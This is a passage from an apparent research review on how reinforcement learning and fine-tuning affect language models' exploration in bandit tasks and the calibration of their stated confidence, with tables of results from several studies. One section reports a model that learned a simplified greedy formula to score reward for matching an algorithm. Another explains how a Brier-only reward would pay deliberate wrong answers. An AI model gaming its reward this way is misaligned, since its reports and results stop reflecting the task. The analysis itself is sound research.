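Later results for Clip-Cov are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Clip-Cov held entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 over a long training run for an agent that took several actions per task. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it gave the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion, accuracy fell to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model began to write until it reached the length limit. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so most groups gave no signal and the covariance rule rarely applied.

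An ordinary entropy bonus is difficult to tune. In Cui and colleagues' tests, coefficients of 0.001 or less had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other runs. An entropy floor adjusts the coefficient automatically to keep entropy above a chosen level. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a floor equal to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37. Most of that initial entropy may come from wrong answers, so a floor based on total entropy can preserve mistakes as easily as it preserves different solution methods.

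### Remedies that direct exploration

A novelty bonus raises the reward for answers that the model has rarely produced. If the bonus were 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of earlier appearances, an answer seen four times would earn an extra 0.25 and one seen 400 times only 0.025. This bonus resembles the margin in an upper confidence bound. Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling is similar but counts only answers in the current group, so it does not distinguish a method that failed a thousand times earlier in training from one the model has never tried.

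Counting how often each answer has been tried is also less useful here than in a bandit problem with random rewards. If the checker is reliable, one attempt shows whether an answer is correct, and repeating it adds no information. The uncertainty is about answers the model has not yet written, so a useful bonus has to reward untried methods rather than just different wording.

Varied strategy prompts directly name methods for the model to use. In Huang and colleagues' version, another language model writes four short descriptions of approaches to each training problem, with no calculations. The model being trained then samples a separate set of answers for each description. An approach that it would have chosen 1% of the time now appears in every group.

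The prompts did not help by themselves. For Qwen3-4B on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, GRPO scored 43.3% with or without them, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 43.3% to 36.6% with them. The score rose to 56.7% only when the researchers also added a penalty that keeps any one approach from gaining probability much faster than the others. Trying several methods therefore did not help while training still favoured one of them. The full method also scored higher than the other training methods at 128 attempts. It directs exploration only towards approaches that the other language model could list in advance, and it gives all four the same number of attempts regardless of earlier results.

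Evolution strategies add randomness to a model's weights instead of its choice of tokens. The developer copies the model many times, makes small random changes to each copy's weights, scores the copies on the task and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Each copy keeps its changes for the whole answer, so it can follow an unusual approach from beginning to end, much as Osband and colleagues' learner keeps one randomly drawn value function for a whole attempt. Their learner's draws vary less as it gathers data, but the noise in a basic evolution strategy stays the same size however much the model has learned about a problem.

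## How language models explore when they make decisions

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn from the text in its prompt. To see whether it explores, researchers describe a bandit problem in the prompt and ask the model to choose an arm. They then add the choice and its reward to the prompt and ask again. Each choice can depend on earlier results, so the researchers can calculate the model's regret as they would for UCB1 or Thompson sampling.

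### Two ways to fail with five arms

Much of the later work builds on *Can large language models explore in-context?*, in which Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All three had been through broad post-training, and newer models have since replaced them. The main problem was a five-armed bandit in which the best arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

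The researchers combined five choices into 32 prompt designs:

- The arms are buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The prompt is neutral or suggests balancing exploration and exploitation.
- The history lists every round or gives only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm.
- The model names one arm or gives a probability for each.
- The model answers immediately or writes out its reasoning first.

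Total reward is a poor measure over so few rounds. Always pulling the best arm would earn 60 on average and choosing at random would earn 44, but luck typically shifts a single run's total by about 5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore used two other measures.

One measure of exploration is the share of runs with a suffix failure, in which the learner never pulls the best arm after a certain round, usually the halfway point. Another is uniformity, which is the least-used arm's share of rounds multiplied by the number of arms. If five arms received 60, 15, 10, 10 and 5 of 100 pulls, the score would be 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. A score of 1 means equal use of every arm. A good learner has few suffix failures, and its uniformity falls as it learns which arms to avoid.

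The table shows results for GPT-4, with ten runs per prompt. The basic prompt presented the arms as buttons, used neutral wording, gave the full history, and asked for one arm without reasoning. On the scaled reward, 0 is the average reward of an inferior arm and 1 is the average reward of the best arm.

| Learner | Suffix failures | Uniformity | Greedy choices | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
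| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Upper confidence bound | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in half of its runs but still had a higher median reward than either of the standard algorithms. Its runs fell into two groups, those in which it quickly found the best arm and stayed with it, and those in which it hardly ever pulled that arm. In a longer test of 20 runs with 500 rounds each, more than 60% of the runs ended in a suffix failure, and GPT-4 earned clearly less reward than the standard algorithms.

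Asking GPT-4 to give a probability for each arm removed the suffix failures, but the model then spread its pulls fairly evenly until the end and did not use what it had learned.

The only combination of model and prompt that avoided both problems was GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 with a prompt that presented the choices as buttons, hinted that the model should explore, summarised the history and repeated a reminder to reason first. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3%, compared with 12% when the prompt listed every round instead of a summary. The summary helps substantially, but in more complicated problems there may be no short list of averages that contains everything a learner needs.

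*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) later reported a similar dependence on wording. GPT-4 often settled early on the worse of two arms unless the prompt included an explicit instruction to explore.

### Gathering evidence and using it

A model can do badly on a bandit problem because it gathers too little evidence or because it misreads the evidence it has. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) separately tested how well models gather evidence and how well they interpret it.

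In a test of exploitation, each model received a complete history of five arms and had to name the arm with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when the history was longer or the averages were closer together, whereas GPT-5 mini was right every time. Some of GPT-4's earlier failures were therefore probably mistakes in reading the history rather than failures to explore.

Newer models still had trouble when the best action depended on the context. The researchers compared them with linear regression, a basic statistical method that fits a straight line to the data. In one task, the contexts were descriptions of objects in a room and the rewards did not follow a straight line, which should have put regression at a disadvantage. Regression still chose the best action about 70% of the time, and every model, including GPT-5.2, did significantly worse.

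The models were more useful for exploring very large sets of actions. For example, a bandit algorithm can't try every possible title for a scientific paper. Harris and Slivkins had a model read the abstract and suggest a short list of titles, then let a standard bandit algorithm learn which one earned the most reward. This worked much better than the simpler ways of choosing candidates they tested.

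*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to measure how language models and people gather evidence, separately from how they use it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so they are useful only for the information they give. The researchers blocked up to three buttons in each round.

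At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red, its chance rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%

If A shows green, its chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 6%. The best strategy in this game is always to press the available button with the highest chance, so a good player stays with A after a red and switches to another button after a green.

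A perfect player would win 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best model. To explain each player's shortfall, the researchers calculated how often the player would have won with the same presses but a perfect final decision. The difference between this figure and 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling, and the rest of the shortfall is from poor inference.

For the eight models that played both with and without extended reasoning, reasoning reduced the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points on average but the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched or exceeded people at inference, but every model was worse than people at sampling, and that difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

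A model can sample poorly in this game even if it isn't too greedy. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 varied its presses but barely used the evidence. The buttons it pressed had, on average, little more than a 25% chance of being the biased one, and random pressing would achieve 25%.

### Random and directed exploration in people and models

Psychologists have found that people use both random and directed exploration. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated both kinds from the choices of people and of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It compared models that reason before answering with similar models that do not.

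One task had two arms whose average payouts stayed the same for ten rounds. Reasoning increased directed exploration, and the reasoning models used about as much of both kinds of exploration as people did. The other task had four arms whose average payouts drifted over 300 rounds. An arm that was poor at round 20 could be the best by round 100, so a player had to keep returning to neglected arms. Reasoning again increased directed exploration, but the models used it less effectively than people did. People had lower regret than both the models and the standard algorithms.

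The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested the GPT-5 family and several smaller models on three search tasks. In one, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve by querying its height at chosen positions. The curve had many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. The baseline was a short program that made 80% of its queries at positions spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far.

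With 48 queries, the program reached 97% of the maximum height on the main example, while GPT-5 reached 72%, down from 85% with 36 queries. The models tended to find a moderate peak early and then search around it. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's score with 48 queries from 77% to 58% but raised GPT-5 nano's from 31% to 48%. The gap between the models and the baseline was smaller in some other cases. On a task that involved searching a tree, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 95% with 60 queries, compared with 97% for the baseline.

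JafariRaviz and colleagues also divided the same total number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. They proved that this could not help an optimal searcher on these tasks, but it consistently helped the models, probably because each new run starts without the early discovery that kept the previous run searching in the same place.

### Labels that replace exploration

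Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language model reads the names of the arms. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested this in *Semantic Bandits* with three arms. In the simplest version, the arms always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so a learner needed to pull each arm only once to find the best one. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always pulling the best arm) to 1 (always pulling the worst).

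| Model | Meaningless labels | Correct rank labels | Reversed rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The bandit algorithm UCB1 scores 0.15 whatever the labels are, and Qwen and Gemini did about as well when the labels were random strings such as "f4tjo5". When the labels accurately ranked the arms as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", the models could skip exploration and lose almost nothing. When the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest", Qwen and Olmo mostly kept pulling the worst arm, although trying the others once would have shown the mistake.

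A learner can reasonably believe an informative label at first, so the test partly measures how much a model relies on its prompt. But a learner with many rounds left should still check the label.

The models also explored much more when the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75 than when the rewards were positive, although the differences between arms were the same. Subtracting 100 from every reward would not change any of UCB1's choices. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models evaluate rewards against a scale learned in pretraining, on which a positive number counts as good enough to stop searching.

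### Fine-tuning models on bandit problems

All of these models had received broad post-training, which does not specifically teach them to solve bandit problems. Two studies examined narrow fine-tuning on such problems. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

Before this training, the smallest model tried only 40% of the arms in problems with ten arms and 50 rounds, and the larger two tried 65%. They rarely tried a new arm after the first ten rounds. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its history, even if that arm gave low rewards. The largest mostly did not do this, but it still favored the best arm it had already tried.

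The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the upper confidence bound calculation and act on it. It identified the right arm in 87% of cases, but in those cases it pulled that arm only 21% of the time and made a greedy choice 58% of the time. A greedy choice here means pulling the arm with the highest index among those already tried. This can differ from the right choice only when the right arm is one the model has never pulled, so the model often worked out that it should try a new arm and then pulled one it had already tried.

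Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, using rewards from a pool of 512 bandit problems and a KL penalty. Regret fell in both models. The smallest also explored more: the share of arms it tried fell during the first 10,000 updates but had risen by 12% after 30,000. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried arm raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%, and lowered regret again.

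Making the models try every arm once at the start was simpler and worked even better. The largest model then came close to the performance of the upper confidence bound algorithm without any training. It could choose well once it had data on every arm, so its shortfall came from not collecting that data on its own.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what such training teaches. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The supervised examples showed the full upper confidence bound calculation in a fixed template. Each reinforcement learning run used one of three rewards: the chosen arm's actual payout, a score based on that arm's true average, or a point for choosing the same arm as the upper confidence bound algorithm.

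The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 problems of the kind used in training, each with five arms and 300 rounds. The researchers counted suffix failures from round 150 onwards.

| Learner | Average reward | Best arm pulled | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before bandit training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
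| RL, actual payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| RL, true averages | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| RL, matching the algorithm | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training raised the average reward but also produced some runs in which the model permanently stopped pulling the best arm. The starting model never did this, though it kept pulling inferior arms much longer than necessary.

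These failures occurred in only a few runs. The 9.4% is six runs of 64, and the 4.7% is three. If training made no difference, chance would produce a split of six failures to none about 3% of the time, and three to none about a quarter of the time. The model trained on actual payouts also had no more failures than the upper confidence bound algorithm. The researchers had set that algorithm's margin of error at about a third of UCB1's, which made it settle on an arm sooner. The rise in greedy choices is much larger and appears with all four kinds of training.

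### How a model learned to stop checking

The model that earned points for matching the algorithm provides a specific explanation for its failures. The algorithm calculates its index as

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln t / N)

where t is the total number of pulls and N is the number of pulls of that arm. In 98% of its written reasoning, the model instead used a formula equivalent to

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln(N + 1) / N)

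With this change, pulling other arms no longer increases the margin for a neglected one. Suppose the best of two arms happens to give a reward of −0.2 on its first pull, while the other averages 0.6. Under the model's formula, the neglected arm's index stays at −0.2 + 0.42 = 0.22. Under the original formula, its margin keeps growing, and the algorithm returns to it after about 40 pulls.

Chen and colleagues argue that the reward encouraged this. Late in a run, the algorithm itself nearly always chooses the arm with the highest average, so a model can earn most of the points by being greedy. The model also often made arithmetic mistakes, and when it departed from its own formula, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time.

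The supervised model copied the algorithm more faithfully, but because it was trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, it made systematic errors in calculations with negative rewards. It then often ignored its own results, which made its worst runs much worse on other kinds of bandit.

### How a better average can hide lasting failures

A learner that sometimes fails permanently can still have a lower average regret than one that never does. For example, when two arms' average rewards differ by 0.2, a cautious learner might always find the better arm but pull the worse one 60 times in the first 300 rounds, with that count growing only logarithmically afterward. A hasty learner might pull the worse arm ten times in 94% of its runs, but in the other 6% pull the better arm ten times and then never again.

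| Rounds | Cautious, average regret | Hasty, average regret | Hasty, median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 19.4 | 121.8 | 2.0 |

After 300 rounds, the hasty learner's average regret is less than half the cautious learner's. But the failed runs add 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 to its average every round, while the cautious learner's regret grows more slowly, so the hasty learner's average becomes the higher of the two soon after round 1,000. The median never shows this problem because more than half of the runs succeed.

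Chen and colleagues trained their models on runs of 50 rounds, too short for the cautious strategy in this example to outperform the hasty one. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the hasty strategy. That is appropriate if the model will only ever face short problems, but not if it will face long ones or if a single bad run would do great harm, as when a clinical trial permanently abandons the best treatment.

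### Does uniform text predict poor exploration?

Making a model's output more random should improve exploration if uniform text causes poor exploration, but one small test found no clear improvement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran two of their GPT-4 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1. At the higher temperature, suffix failures fell from five runs in ten to four with the basic prompt, and from three to two with a prompt that included a hint, a summary and ordinary instructions to reason. A difference of one run could easily be due to chance. In their exploitation tests, Harris and Slivkins found that temperature made no significant difference.

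Raising the temperature is unlikely to help much. Suppose that, after some bad luck, a model gives a suboptimal arm a probability of 0.99 and each of the other four arms 0.0025. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 0.83 and 0.04. The model will then choose the best arm about once in 24 rounds, but it will choose each of the three bad arms just as often. If its probabilities stay the same, it behaves like an epsilon-greedy learner with a constant ε.

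Temperature can also change the text without changing the decision. A model might write "Blue has the best average, so I choose blue" in one run and "I'll stay with blue, the top earner so far" in another. The different wording would raise a lexical diversity score, but the model chooses the same arm both times.

A model can write nearly the same thing every time and still explore well if what it writes is a good rule for using the history. Chen and colleagues trained a model on supervised examples that all followed one template, so its text was probably very uniform, though they did not measure this. Its average reward was still slightly higher than that of the algorithm it imitated. Schmied and colleagues likewise found that supervised fine-tuning on runs of the upper confidence bound algorithm brought a model's regret close to the algorithm's.

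Exploration is more closely related to how varied a model's choices are than to how varied its text is. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the models whose choices became greedier also developed lasting failures. But varied choices are not enough for good exploration. GPT-4 spread its choices evenly over five arms and GPT-5 pressed buttons nearly at random, and neither explored well.

Similar outputs could do more harm when a model proposes the options. If all of its suggested titles for a paper are similar, a bandit algorithm can only find the best of them. If that title earns 0.1 less than a very different one the model never suggested, expected regret grows by at least 0.1 per round, however well the algorithm explores. Independent search runs also help only if they differ. Fine-tuning that makes stories more alike might make candidate lists and parallel searches less useful, but none of these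 studies tested that.

A direct test would compare a base model with fine-tuned versions of the same model, but no one appears to have done this on bandit problems. The model that Chen and colleagues label "Pretrain" had already been through general instruction tuning, and Guiomar and colleagues use "Base" for models that had to answer with a single token. The saved checkpoints of Olmo 3 would make the test possible. Researchers could give each checkpoint a plain-text history of pulls and rewards to continue, then check whether suffix failures become more common at the same training stages where the text becomes less varied.

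## What a model's stated confidence measures, and how fine-tuning changes it

Thompson sampling keeps a posterior over the value of each action and uses it to decide what to try next. A language model in a bandit game has no explicit posterior, but it can report how certain it is when asked. Fine-tuning affects these reports and two other signs of a model's certainty.

### Three readings of certainty

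To measure a model's confidence in an answer, researchers can look up the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, count how often repeated samples agree, or ask the model how confident it is. Suppose a model reasons in writing about the date of a treaty and settles on 1648 in six of ten samples and 1659 in the other four. The reasoning already contains the year when the model writes its final answer, so the answer tokens have a probability of about 0.99 in every sample. When asked how confident it is, the model writes "90%". Its measured confidence in 1648 is therefore 99%, 60% or 90%, depending on the method.

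Token probabilities also depend on wording. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a claim with many possible phrasings can have a low probability in each of them, even if the model consistently makes that claim. Grouping samples by meaning avoids this problem, but the samples can all give the same wrong answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen2.5 model whose answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although its internal activations indicated uncertainty.

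Researchers can collect a model's stated confidence from a single answer, even when a company hides the model's probabilities. But the model generates this statement as it does any other text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that the training data, the conversation and training for helpfulness all influence it. Confidence expressed in words is harder to score than a number because people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

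### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins, and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

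where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 90% and five with 30%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.05, or 0.20.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. The model in the example is right half the time, so it could reduce its ECE to zero by stating 50% for every answer. Its confidence would then not help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that constant confidence can produce a low ECE in general. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer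 has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.60 for the ten answers above and 0.50 for a model that always states the same number.

### Early measurements

Lin and colleagues believed they were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on a narrow set of about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type.

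The skill carried over only partly to other arithmetic. On questions with several valid answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points, compared with 34 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the gap was 19 points, compared with 9 for both token probabilities and a fixed number chosen from the training data. GPT-3 did almost as well on this test with 50 examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may mostly have taught it to express something it could already estimate.

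Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. For open questions, the researchers showed a model its own answer and measured the probability it gave that the answer was true. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were not well calibrated there.

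OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measures the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters A to D on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Before broad post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct, but the match was much worse afterwards. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the same change for Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

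In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models with broad RLHF training on three sets of questions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) also examined methods that use agreement among sampled answers, either alone or combined with stated confidence.

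Stated confidence can still be poorly calibrated even when it is more accurate than damaged token probabilities. *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience* (2024) notes that models prompted to express uncertainty in words tended to be overconfident and did badly on problems that needed a lot of reasoning. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% among five commercial models. They also cite a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers about the sources of news excerpts 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

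### How fine-tuning causes overconfidence

The loss of variety can itself make token probabilities and agreement among samples misleading. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and A is right on 70% of such questions and B on the other 30%. Sampling from these probabilities gives a correct answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, whereas always choosing A gives one 70% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours a model that always chooses A. Its token probability for A and the agreement among its samples would both be close to 100%, though A would still be right only 70% of the time. Milder training that only squared the two probabilities and rescaled them would still raise A's probability to 0.84.

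Stated confidence can also go wrong because an ordinary correctness reward ignores it. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whether the model states 51% or 100% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward encourages guessing, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They cite work, including *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), showing that initially well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning.

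In preference training, raters may also favour confident wording. Ulmer and colleagues summarise research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong, while hedged statements built more lasting trust. A rater who compares two responses once and never learns which was right would be swayed by confident wording and have no later reason to discount it. But that research concerns people judging other people, so it makes this explanation plausible but does not test it on the raters who train language models.

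### The Brier score

Training can make confident mistakes costly by including a score for the stated probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 70% costs on average

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

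Stating 100% costs nothing when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.30 on average. In general, the expected cost for a true chance p is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so an honest report is always best. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

The Brier score also depends on how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. For the ten answers in the earlier example, the score is 0.29. Stating 50% every time would lower it to 0.25, but stating 60% for the first five answers and 40% for the others would lower it further, to 0.24.

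Using the Brier score alone as a reward would encourage deliberate mistakes, since a model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% and pay no penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier score from the usual correctness reward. The expected reward becomes

p² − (q − p)²

A model earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns an average of 0.49 and stating 100% earns 0.40, while a deliberate mistake with a stated confidence of 0% earns nothing. A logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work here, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the deliberate mistake.

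### Training with a reward for calibration

Damani and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on trivia, mathematics and science.

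| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model was already very overconfident in its stated numbers, so reinforcement learning did not create the problem. Training on correctness alone lowered the ECE on HotpotQA because the model answered more questions correctly, not because its confidence reports improved. The trained model apparently stated 100% confidence in every answer. A model that did this would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which is 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tasks, and these are exactly the ECEs in the table. The model's AUROC was also 0.50 in both cases, as it would be if its confidence never varied. Damani and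 colleagues' general statement that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is therefore true of the ECE only outside the trained domain.

Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Outside that domain, the error was half the base model's but still large, at 0.21. Training only on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 after training on correctness alone.

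Changing the reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers asked the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

The correctness-only model's token probabilities were about as badly calibrated as its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. But their AUROC was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier score. The probabilities were much too high overall, but they contained information about which answers were right that was missing from the model's stated confidence.

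### Where calibration acts in the network

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked inside a model to see what this kind of training changes. Their reward for a stated confidence p is 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong, which is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues' reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had broad post-training, on the narrow task of factual question answering. In the main test, its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its average stated confidence from 87% to 40%, close to its accuracy of 36%.

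The researchers converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Before training, the late layers favoured a high confidence number whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, they shifted towards a low number for many of the wrong answers. At the point where the model stated its confidence, the geometry of the activations barely changed at any layer. The model's token predictions changed most at the confidence number.

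Replacing the activations at random points in the reasoning had more effect than replacing them at the confidence number, which had almost none. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model assembles information about its reliability throughout the reasoning, and that training changes how the late layers turn this information into a number. They describe the replacement test as suggestive rather than conclusive. They also attribute the information about reliability to the "pretrained model", but their starting model was instruction-tuned, so the information could come from pretraining or the later stages.

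In a separate experiment, they used rewards to train the model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning. The reward was highest for a correct answer without the marker and lowest for a wrong answer without it. After training, the marker appeared with about 82% of wrong answers, up from 46%, but also with 36% of correct ones, up from 3% (calculated here from the published rates). This training changed the late layers' activations much more than training on a final confidence number did.

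Calibration improved by different amounts even within factual question answering. Expected calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, but only from 0.24 to 0.21 on TriviaQA. The trained model answered 68% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with an average confidence of about 48%, so training had turned overconfidence into underconfidence on the easiest of the five datasets. Guo and colleagues did not test coding or tasks that require many actions.

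They repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, which reached an ECE of 0.04 but mostly stated low confidence. Since it answered only 21% of the questions correctly, uniformly low confidence would nearly match its accuracy without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

### When a model rarely tries other confidence values

Wang and colleagues describe a similar lack of variety in the confidence reasoning models state, and treat it as a failure of exploration. They sampled ten answers per mathematics question from off-the-shelf versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B. For each model, fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 50%, and the confidences for wrong answers clustered at the same high values as those for right answers.

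In a simplified model with one logit for each confidence value, the expected update to a value's logit is its probability times its advantage over the model's average score. Suppose the true chance of being right is 30%, and the model states 95% with a probability of 0.99 and 30% with a probability of 0.01. The expected Brier losses are 0.63 and 0.21, so stating 30% is much better. But the expected update to the 30% logit is only about 0.004, compared with 0.106 if the model stated each number half the time. The better answer gains probability slowly because the model rarely gives it, as also happens with rare solution methods.

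Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward did not remove this clustering. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the responses to a question are correct, the target is 0.7 for the correct ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones. They then balance the data so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

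The table gives averages for eight mathematics datasets and eight datasets on other subjects. The starting model had already been through general fine-tuning.

| Further training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
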